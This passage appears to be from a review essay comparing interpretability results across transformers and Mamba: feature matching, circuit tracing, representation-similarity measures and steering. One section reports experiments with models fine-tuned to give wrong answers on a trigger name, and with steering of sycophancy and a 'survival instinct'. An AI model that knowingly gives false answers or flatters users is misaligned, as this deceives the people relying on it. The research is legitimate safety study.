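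To check this impression, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the complexity of features based on the passages that activated them most. A feature for an opening bracket would rate 1, and one for return statements in code would rate 4. Simpler features had closer matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia model. Complex features are therefore harder to match even between two transformers, and comparing each feature's match score in Mamba with its score in the second Pythia largely removes the effect of complexity.

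A lower correlation doesn't always mean the features are different. Two features might both respond to legal language, but one might respond most strongly to contracts and the other to court judgments. A person would give them the same label, even though their correlation might be only 0.5.

The excellent matches among simple features are unsurprising. Both models receive exactly the same tokens and carry information about them in the residual stream, so it would be surprising if either lacked a feature that responds to an opening bracket. The features that matter most for alignment, such as one that tracks whether a request is harmful, would be much more complex, and there is the least evidence about complex features. GPT-4o gave its highest complexity rating to so few features that Wang and colleagues left that category out of their chart.

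### The same algorithm, one token late

Two models could have matching features and still use them in different calculations, so Wang and colleagues also traced the circuit behind induction. Induction lets a model that has read "Mrs Abernathy" predict "Abernathy" when "Mrs" appears again.

The researchers used a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with a different name, then copied internal activity from the altered run into a single path of the original run and measured how far the model's score for "Abernathy" fell. A large drop means that path was carrying the information. In tests on random tokens, replacing Mamba's state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing the state at any other layer never lowered it by much more than 2.

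They then looked for the position where the information entered that state. Suppose the text is "Mrs Abernathy smiled", with one token per word. Mamba stores the name at "smiled", one position later than one would expect. A short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it, brings "Mrs" and "Abernathy" together there, and the layer writes the pair into its state. Mamba can then retrieve the name when "Mrs" appears again.

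Transformers and Mamba both join a word to its predecessor, store the pair, and look it up when the first word appears again. A transformer does this with an induction head and an earlier head that supports it. Mamba does it with a delay, and Wang and colleagues call its version "off by one". They saw the same delay in a different task, where the model has to work out which of two people receives a gift. Mamba's design doesn't require the delay, and they could not explain it.

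Whether this counts as the same circuit depends on the standard. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* distinguishes circuits in similar positions in two models from circuits with similar internal structures. The induction circuits have similar structures, at least if the description ignores whether a convolution or an attention head does the joining. Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by inspection and did not quantify it. Because of the delay, someone who looked for the name in Mamba's state at the name's own position would not find it.

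### Nearly every feature "aligned"

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features that Mamba has and transformers lack, comparing one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one middle layer of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features were strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia.

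They ignored how strongly a feature fired and recorded only whether its activity was above zero. They then measured the Jaccard overlap of each pair, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An overlap of 1 means the features fire on exactly the same tokens. The best overlaps in this study ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues counted a feature as aligned if its overlap was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features met that threshold.

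They say they chose that cut-off after seeing the range of scores, so "99.98% aligned" describes where most of the scores fell within a narrow and fairly low range. Even the best pair in the study was far from identical. If two features fire equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means each does not fire on about 42% of the tokens that activate the other.

The study also lacks a null baseline, the score that unrelated features would get. Nagaraj and colleagues concede this and suggest random pairs as a remedy. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. If two unrelated features each fire on a fraction p of tokens, their expected overlap is about:

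J = p / (2 − p)

For features that fire on 1% of tokens, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005, so an overlap of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a relation. For features that fire on half of all tokens, chance overlap is 0.33, and at 52% it reaches 0.35. Sparse autoencoders should produce features that fire rarely, but counting every activation above zero could include many faint, meaningless ones. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features fired. The narrow range of scores is suspicious, because a mixture of real matches and failures should produce some scores near 1 and others near 0.

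Three Mamba features did not pass. One fires on the "External links" headings of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. The third fires on times in tables, slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and fragments of foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia fires only on the line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to put unrelated oddities into one feature. But their autoencoder for Mamba had 12,288 features and the one for Pythia had 32,768, and, as they note, a smaller set might merge unrelated things whatever the architecture.

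### Similar activity, different function

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, appear to contradict both studies. They report high similarity of activity between Mamba and a transformer (0.78) but low similarity of function (0.23), and say that only 5% of features could transfer from one to the other. They conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

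These figures are hard to use. They appear in one paragraph of an appendix to a paper mainly about improving Mamba's performance, and the paper doesn't define either kind of similarity or give its criterion for a transferable feature. We therefore can't tell whether 0.23 is low for this measure, or what two transformers with different seeds would have scored.

The models Mohan and colleagues compared also differ in more than architecture. They describe the transformer, GPT-2 Small, as trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, whereas Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile. Any difference between the models could therefore come from their training data. Mohan and colleagues also use "feature" differently from Wang and colleagues, who expanded 768 numbers into 24,576 sparse features. Mohan and colleagues compressed the 768 numbers into 230, and say they wanted a compact summary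 rather than a large dictionary of separate concepts.

The paper also gives more concrete evidence that the two models work differently. Disrupting selected directions in Mamba raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 40 to 231 on questions about capital cities. A comparable change to the transformer lowered its perplexity from 121 to 79. Mamba may store such facts in fewer places, but the models were trained on different text, which weakens this comparison too.

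### Why the figures differ

The three studies measured different things, so their results can all be correct. Suppose a feature in each model fires strongly on the same 1,000 tokens and very faintly on 1,000 others, which are different for each feature. The correlation between the two features is close to 1, because the faint activity hardly affects it. Their Jaccard overlap is 1,000 out of 3,000, or 0.33, because it counts faint and strong activity equally. A pair that Wang and colleagues would have scored above 0.95 could therefore fall below the cut-off that Nagaraj and colleagues used. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would also have an overlap of 0.33, so the overlap alone can't distinguish the two cases.

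Neither measure shows how a model uses a feature. Suppose both models have a feature for opening quotation marks. One might use it to predict a closing mark, and the other to predict more informal words. The features would fire on the same tokens and get a perfect score on both measures, but changing them would have different effects. Features can therefore be very similar in activity with little similarity in function, even if we can't rely on Mohan and colleagues' particular numbers.

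The evidence suggests that small Transformers and Mamba models (under 200 million parameters), trained on the same text with the same tokeniser, form many features that respond to the same tokens, especially simple features. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who also compared two Pythia models to show how similar features are when the architecture is the same. Nagaraj and colleagues found overlaps that are consistent with this result but add little support without a null baseline.

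Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that the statistics of language determine which features a network learns more than the architecture does. This is a plausible reading of the Pythia and Mamba results. If they are right, the shared features belong in the starting data row of the scheme adapted from Mariscal, and we have no reason to expect them in a system that never learned from human text.

### Larger models and a hybrid

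*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares four transformers that have different tokenisers and training sets. The models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, come from different developers and each have about a billion parameters. Because their tokenisers split text in different places, the researchers divided each passage into stretches that ended at the same point for all four models, and compared the models' activity there.

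The researchers trained one list of features for all four models, rather than training separate autoencoders and looking for matching features afterwards. Each model had its own encoder and decoder to translate its activity into the shared list and back. The training also required the features active in one model to help rebuild the activity of the others. The shared list explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate autoencoders did.

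A shared feature's activity in two different models typically had a correlation of 0.785. This is 1.8 times the correlation for autoencoders that were trained separately and matched afterwards, which must therefore have been about 0.44. All four models are transformers, yet 0.44 is well below the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found between a transformer and a Mamba. The two studies used different kinds of autoencoder and different layers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But we would expect such a gap if much of the similarity between Pythia and Mamba came from their shared text and tokeniser.

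Training pushed the four models towards using the same features, so it produced some of their agreement. But it did not directly reward features for having the same meaning in each model, so the results on meaning are more informative. One description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features. Those features may not be typical, because the automatic labelling method found a clear shared description in only about a tenth of cases, although it did no better on separate autoencoders.

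Ognev and colleagues also found a gap between features' meaning and function. They scored each feature on how well it reflected the model's input and on how it influenced the output. Across pairs of models, the correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores, which they call partial alignment. Strengthening the same feature often pushed all four models towards the same concept, but features that detected single tokens never had this effect. Single-token features, which match best between Pythia and Mamba, may therefore be among the least useful for controlling a model.

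Finally, the researchers tried a hybrid, Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a close relative of the state-space update. They kept the list of features fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder. The resulting autoencoder explained 97% as much of the hybrid's activity as one made specifically for it. They also checked six features for particular concepts, including one that responded to evaluative language in two languages. These features fired in the same contexts in the hybrid as in the transformers.

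This is the best evidence so far that features more complex than punctuation can carry over to a model with much less attention. But the new encoder had learned to match the transformers' features, so the experiment shows only that researchers can translate the hybrid's activity into a list of features made for transformers. An autoencoder trained on the hybrid alone might have divided the same activity into quite different features.

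## When does a resemblance between models mislead?

Two networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about the world. Astrobiologists face a similar problem, because chemistry without life can produce many of the signs of life.

In 1996 a team led by NASA scientists reported possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. The rock contained organic molecules, magnetite crystals like those some bacteria make, and tiny worm-like shapes that resembled fossil cells. The claim was immediately controversial, as *Life on Venus?* recounts, and other researchers later found ways each feature could have formed without life. The crystals' resemblance to bacterial ones therefore did not show that microbes had made them.

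In 2021 a group that included NASA scientists proposed a scale for rating confidence that life has been detected, which Sky & Telescope's *Grave Expectations* compares to the scale astronomers use for asteroid threats. A claim starts at level 1, with a signal that life might have caused. It moves up as researchers rule out contamination (level 2), show that life could produce the signal in that setting (level 3), and show that the known non-living sources are implausible there (level 4). The top three levels require a separate sign of life (level 5), observations that rule out explanations proposed since the announcement (level 6), and a confirmed prediction of how the organisms would behave (level 7).

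A recent case from Mars is still well short of the top. In September 2025 NASA reported a "potential biosignature" in a mudstone nicknamed Cheyava Falls, which the Perseverance rover had sampled the year before. The rock contains organic carbon and dark-rimmed spots with two minerals, vivianite and greigite, that microbes on Earth can produce. Chemistry without life can also produce them, for instance in hot or acidic conditions, but the rock shows no sign of such conditions. As of December 2026, no spacecraft has set out to fetch the sample from Mars, and whether life produced the minerals remains an open question.

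Level 4 covers only the non-living sources that scientists have thought of. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of Life Detection*, call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. They argue that, for most potential biosignatures, scientists have not explored the possible explanations well enough to reliably estimate the probability of life. They recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and gives probabilities only where both are good enough. Gillen, in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, would similarly reserve the word "biosignature" for phenomena whose non-living causes researchers have reasonably explored and ruled out.

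None of these papers is about neural networks, so applying their caution to models extends their work. When comparing two models, the counterpart of a non-living process would be anything that raises the similarity score without the models having learned the same thing about the world.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, objective or kind of training data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows because both come from the same world. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI built quite differently from a transformer should still represent the world much as a transformer does.

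The reasons given for convergence concern learning in general. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs than a network that does one. A larger network is more likely to come close to the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which limits how much large networks can differ. In the scheme adapted from Mariscal, these reasons would put convergence among the general findings, in the row for principles of learning.

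Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. It does best if it gives each observation a vector such that:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The ratio in brackets is how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If lightning and thunder occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text will arrive at the same products.

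Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the name, because in this derivation the networks converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the data. A system whose data sampled the world differently would therefore learn different statistics.

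The experimental evidence came from existing models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled vision models' arrangement of the matching pictures. The similarity between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

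### Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA

Their main measure was nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, find the k items that each model places closest to it, and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average shared fraction:

overlap = average over items i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two lists of neighbours for item i. Take five photographs with captions and set k to 2:

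| Item | Nearest two for the image model | Nearest two for the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | lion, dog | dog, lion | 2 of 2 |
| Lion | cat, dog | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | cat, lion | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Car | bus, lion | bus, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | car, lion | car, lion | 2 of 2 |

The language model puts the dog near the car, perhaps because both captions mention a driveway. The models share eight of ten neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours and lists chosen at random would share half their entries on average. With 1,024 items and k set to 10, as in the experiment by Huh and colleagues, random lists would share only about 1% of their entries.

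The other common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put one model's vectors for n inputs in the rows of a table X and the other model's in a table Y, and subtract the average from each column. Then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when numbers in one table rise and fall with numbers in the other, and the bottom rescales the result so that identical tables score 1. Rotating one model's vectors or enlarging them all equally doesn't change the score. CKA is global because it uses the size of the similarity between every pair of inputs. Neighbour overlap is local and uses distances only to find the nearest few items.

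### What the scores look like for unrelated networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that network width and depth can both inflate these scores.

Width is the number of entries in each vector. When two networks are wide, some of their entries will line up by chance. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n rows (one per input) and d columns, CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 columns, that comes to 0.8. Activity in real networks is less spread out than random numbers, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it still grows with width. More capable language models also tend to be wider, so this chance similarity can be mistaken for convergence.

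Depth inflates similarity scores because researchers usually report the highest score from any pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600. Mamba's extra layers likewise gave Pythia's features more chances of a good match.

The remedy is a permutation null baseline. Gröger and colleagues kept the pictures in order, shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and calculated the score again. Shuffling leaves each network's width, depth and spread of activity as they were and destroys only the pairing. After repeating this many times, they took the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

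calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If the raw CKA is 0.40 and the shuffled baseline τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14. When the score was a maximum over layers, the calibration applied each shuffle to all the layers and took the maximum again, so the baseline included the benefit of searching across layers.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA scores with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width, so calibration had little inflation to remove.

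Global convergence therefore largely disappeared, but local agreement remained. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things they represent as near each other. The result weakens Huh and colleagues' case less than it might seem, since they mainly measured neighbour overlap and had reported only a weak trend for CKA. It is a bigger problem for later work that relied on raw CKA.

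Shuffling doesn't correct for shared ancestry, however, so a calibrated score can still be high because both models learned from overlapping web pages.

### How detailed the agreement is

Two models can also agree on an item's nearest neighbor only because the collection is small. Among 1,024 varied pictures, there may be only one other car to match with a photograph of a particular car, and both models will choose it. Among millions of pictures, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million.

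Some fall in overlap was inevitable, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. Vision and language models evidently agree on broad categories but differ on how items are arranged within them. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the local agreement that remained after their calibration is fairly coarse.

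Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increased agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still lower than between two vision models or two language models. This suggests that missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap.

In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between local and global measures was itself confused, because the measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap measures which items go together, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. To separate scale from degree of similarity, the researchers used a global measure that ignored distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common.

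By this measure, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. I think the tree reflects global structure less than it seems to. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up more than half of the total. This may partly explain why its scores followed neighbour overlap so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

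Their results on distance are more persuasive. They gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed about its length:

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the rescaled distances, and τ here sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at a tolerance of 1, 39% at 0.1 and almost nothing at 0.01. Average neighbour agreement fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original level at those settings, and agreement between trees fell almost identically. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the totals, but the rise in agreement with capability also flattened. More capable models therefore agree more about which things belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart those things are.

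### Similarity among language models

Language models might resemble each other for deeper reasons, since they all do the same job. In May 2026, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 of them on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. All 16 were transformers that generate text one token at a time, and most of the paper's numbers come from the 14 smaller models.

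Pairs of untrained networks, with random weights, had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. By this measure, training made the networks less alike, so much of the apparent convergence may come from the architecture. Untrained networks may score high because random layers partly preserve the similarities already present in the text, so both networks reflect the input.

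Usama and Chang then split each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in questions in similar ways but work out their answers differently. The untrained networks scored about 0.875, so the high figure may not reflect much learning either. The low figure may not mean that the models reason differently, because late layers also prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies and phrasing could differ there even if they reasoned alike.

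The models were also more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). If similarity came from representing the world correctly, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics did show that pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic.

The final experiment tested whether the models used the information they shared. A probe trained on one model to predict which of its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model. Removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers in the first test, which used just five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a broader test with 224 problems, it changed 5.5%. This is evidence that a shared pattern can have little effect on behaviour, but it is limited because the probe was weak. Always guessing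 the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little information to remove.

A smaller study from August found a similar result for untrained networks when measured by CKA, but not by neighbour overlap. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral and FLAN-T5. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the only pair with a full untrained baseline, CKA in the middle layers fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 after, but neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the discrepancy to a few extremely large values in the trained networks' activity, which can dominate CKA but have less effect on neighbour overlap because it is based on rank.

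This does not seem to explain away Usama and Chang's result, because their neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. The two studies used different models and measured the models' activity in different ways, and nobody has yet reconciled their results.

The August study also compared architecture with data source. Three of its models are transformers in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, while in the part of FLAN-T5 it examined, positions can draw on text in both directions. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three, but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. By that measure, architecture family predicted similarity better than which company had trained the model. Neighbour overlap didn't separate the groups: it was 0.19 to 0.43 among the three and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. One unusual model out of four is weak evidence, and FLAN-T5 also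 had a different training objective.

### What defenders of convergence can reply

Poor captions may explain some of the criticism. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) revisits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that newer language models no longer follow the original trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions that Huh and colleagues had used. It was 0.66 with captions that people had written carefully for the purpose. Cutting those captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clarity seems to matter more than length.

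In the same study, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models passed 0.3 when the captions were good, which was higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, models trained specifically to match pictures with text. So models can agree to a useful degree even when they score only 0.3, though pairs that handled the same kind of data reached about 0.5. These comparisons used 1,024 items at a time, however, so they don't resolve the objection about detail in larger collections.

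Captions also introduce noise, because two people describing one scene will mention different things. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this noise from real disagreement by using several captions for each scene:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability is between 0 and 1, and averaging more observations moves it closer to 1. If the corrected CKA were 0.5, the images were perfectly reliable and a single caption had a reliability of 0.6, the observed score would be 0.3. Kutlu estimated the terms from two captions per video clip and predicted the score for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004. The correction also changed the ranking of models. A small sentence encoder beat every 7-billion-parameter model when the test used single captions, but on the video clips it fell behind the Pythia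 models after correction.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a theory of why models can agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suggest that models share a list of which attributes each object has but give the attributes different weights. Two models might both represent a wolf as furry, wild and four-legged, while one puts much more weight on "wild". Wolves and foxes would then be neighbours in both models, but at different distances. In support of the theory, they found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders were usually more alike across models than the raw activity was. If they are right, the difference in distances matters less than it appears to, since the models would still share the attributes.

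These replies make a good case that vision and language models agree on which things belong together, and that this agreement tends to rise with some capabilities, though it did not rise significantly with mathematical ability. The replies are much weaker evidence that the models are converging on reality itself. The language models learned from text that people wrote and the vision models largely from photographs that people chose to take, so both were shaped by human decisions about what is worth recording. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict how a visual scene will change, and reports some convergence, with limits that depend on architecture. Such comparisons are more relevant to unfamiliar kinds of AI than comparing another pair of language models would be.

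### Checks for a claim of resemblance

The checks can follow the order of the life-detection scale, from faults in the measurement to tests of what the signal does. Cárdenas Piepereit found a measurement fault early on, the equivalent of contamination. When he averaged each model's activity over all the tokens in a text, almost any two words looked identical, because the first token's activity was so large that it dominated the average.

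| Check | What it guards against | Result that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Look for extreme values in the activity | A few numbers deciding the whole score | Unrelated words had a similarity close to 1 |
| Shuffle the pairs and repeat the search over layers | Inflation from width and depth | CKA's correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 |
| Score untrained networks of the same design | Similarity that comes with the architecture | Untrained pairs scored 0.864, trained pairs 0.612 |
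| Score close relatives, such as two training runs of one model | Misjudging what counts as a high score | An overlap of 0.3 beat models trained to match pictures with text |
| Use larger collections and a second kind of measure | Mistaking broad agreement for detailed agreement | Overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 |
| Compare models that learned from different data | Shared ancestry | Most of the models above learned from human text or photographs |
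| Change the shared activity and measure the effect | Patterns that the models hardly use | Only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed |

Few published comparisons pass all seven checks. For example, the study that matched Pythia and Mamba features included a good comparison between closely related models, but Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text. A claim that passes only some of the checks can still be useful if its authors say which rival explanations they tested and which they left open. Vickers and colleagues similarly ask astrobiologists to say how far they have explored the alternatives to life.

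## Which tools for reading and steering models carry over?

Two models can have similar features and still need different tools. Nagaraj and colleagues inferred from their feature matching that circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering would probably transfer from transformers to state-space models "with high fidelity", but did not test any of these methods. Other researchers have, and whether their results count as successful transfer depends on what one expects to transfer.

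A method is a procedure, such as training a probe on a model's activity. A finding is something the procedure reveals, such as that a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones halfway through the network. A trained tool is something the procedure produces, such as the probe with its learned numbers. Many methods should be the easiest to reuse because they need only a network that has a vector at each token. Trained tools are the hardest to reuse because even two transformers that hold the same information usually arrange it along different axes.

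### Steering, lenses and probes in recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the first broad test of whether these tools carry over. The test applied three techniques from transformer research to Mamba and RWKV, which the paper classes as recurrent neural networks (RNNs).

The first technique was steering by added activations. It starts with pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the answer letter, where one letter shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The researcher averages the model's activity h at that letter for each group and subtracts:

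v = average(h | behaviour) − average(h | opposite)

While the model generates text, the researcher multiplies v by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive number should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative number should make it less likely.

Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and a "survival instinct". They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and it barely affected sycophancy in either. Among larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently. Overall, steering had limited success in these tests and worked about as well on the recurrent models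 as on the transformers.

Recurrent models also allow a kind of steering that ordinary transformers don't. A recurrent model's state holds everything it retains from the text, so a researcher can steer the reply by changing only the state, once, just before the reply begins. When Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state, the model wrote its dog story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

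The second technique, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The simplest version applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities directly to the intermediate vector. The tuned lens first corrects the vector with a table A and an offset b, which it learns separately for each layer ℓ:

prediction at layer ℓ = final conversion(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

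This method relies on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. In both, the predictions improved steadily with depth and beat those of the simpler version, as they do in transformers. The one difference was that in Mamba's early layers, the lens returned the token the model had just read, so after "shelf" in the plumber sentence it would show "shelf" rather than a guess at the next word. Mamba uses the same table of vectors to take tokens in and to score them at the end, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

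The third technique is the most relevant to alignment. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over eleven tasks, one standard kind of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and another scored 0.78 and 0.75. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the first probe scored 0.97 on judging the sentiment of a text but only about 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks. A separate detector that looked for unusual activity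 did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

The methods therefore transferred, and so did the finding that a model can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one. Mamba and BTLM were trained on the same text, so this is good evidence about the effect of architecture, though the false answers were artificial and had a very simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues made new vectors, lenses and probes for each model, so no trained tool was carried over from one model to another.

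Success in such tests has not yet led to much practical use. Mohan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that interpretability research had produced few practical improvements in state-space models, although many steering methods exist for transformers. Steering is unreliable in transformers too. According to Barez and colleagues, a steering vector made from one set of examples often works less well on a related task in the same model. So if a vector fails on a new architecture, we can't assume the architecture is the reason.

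### Tracing circuits in Mamba

Circuit analysis, which Paulo and colleagues did not test, tries to explain how a model's parts work together to produce an answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied it to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The model had to complete prompts like "Then Priya, Tom and Ana went to the office. Ana and Priya gave a necklace to". The correct answer is Tom, the only person named once, and the model was right about 96% of the time.

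As Wang and colleagues did for induction, they copied activity from a run with a changed name into the original run, here one layer at a time. The first layer (layer 0) and layer 39 mattered most. To see which layers moved information between words, they blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They always had to restore layer 39, but needed layer 0 in only 18% of cases.

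Layer 39 stores each name one position late, the same delay that Wang and colleagues later described in Mamba's induction circuit. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this to change the model's answer. They averaged the activity for each name over 50 to 100 prompts, subtracted the average for the correct name and added the average for another. The model then favoured the new name more than 95% of the time, so it evidently uses the stored vectors to choose its answer.

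The explanation is still incomplete. Vectors from the first three names in a prompt could replace one another, but not the vectors from the repeated names later on. Some layer before 39 must therefore mark a name as a repeat, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how, or what the later layers do with the answer. An automatic search found a set of connections that was enough for 85% accuracy, but it did not explain what each connection does. Circuit methods evidently work on Mamba, but the study does not show that Mamba solves the task the way a transformer does.

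A circuit search can also find parts that matter and miss others that matter just as much. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found this problem in Mamba-2. In both versions of Mamba, a gate controls how strongly each token overwrites the state, and it opens unusually wide for the marker at the start of a text and for line breaks. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate.

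Jiang and Zhang first selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker, about 5% of all heads in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Switching these heads off raised the model's error on the first few tokens by 1.70 nats more than switching off random heads did. (An increase of 1.70 nats means the probability of the correct token falls to less than a fifth of what it was.) They then selected 254 heads using a rule based on the strongest activity. Only 13 of these were in the first set, but switching off the second set raised the error by 2.40 nats.

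Jiang and Zhang removed the shared heads from both sets and repeated the test with two model sizes and two kinds of token. In all four cases, switching off at least one of the reduced sets still raised the error, so the shared heads did not explain the whole effect. A researcher who had used only the first rule could have reported a genuine circuit and wrongly assumed it was the only one.

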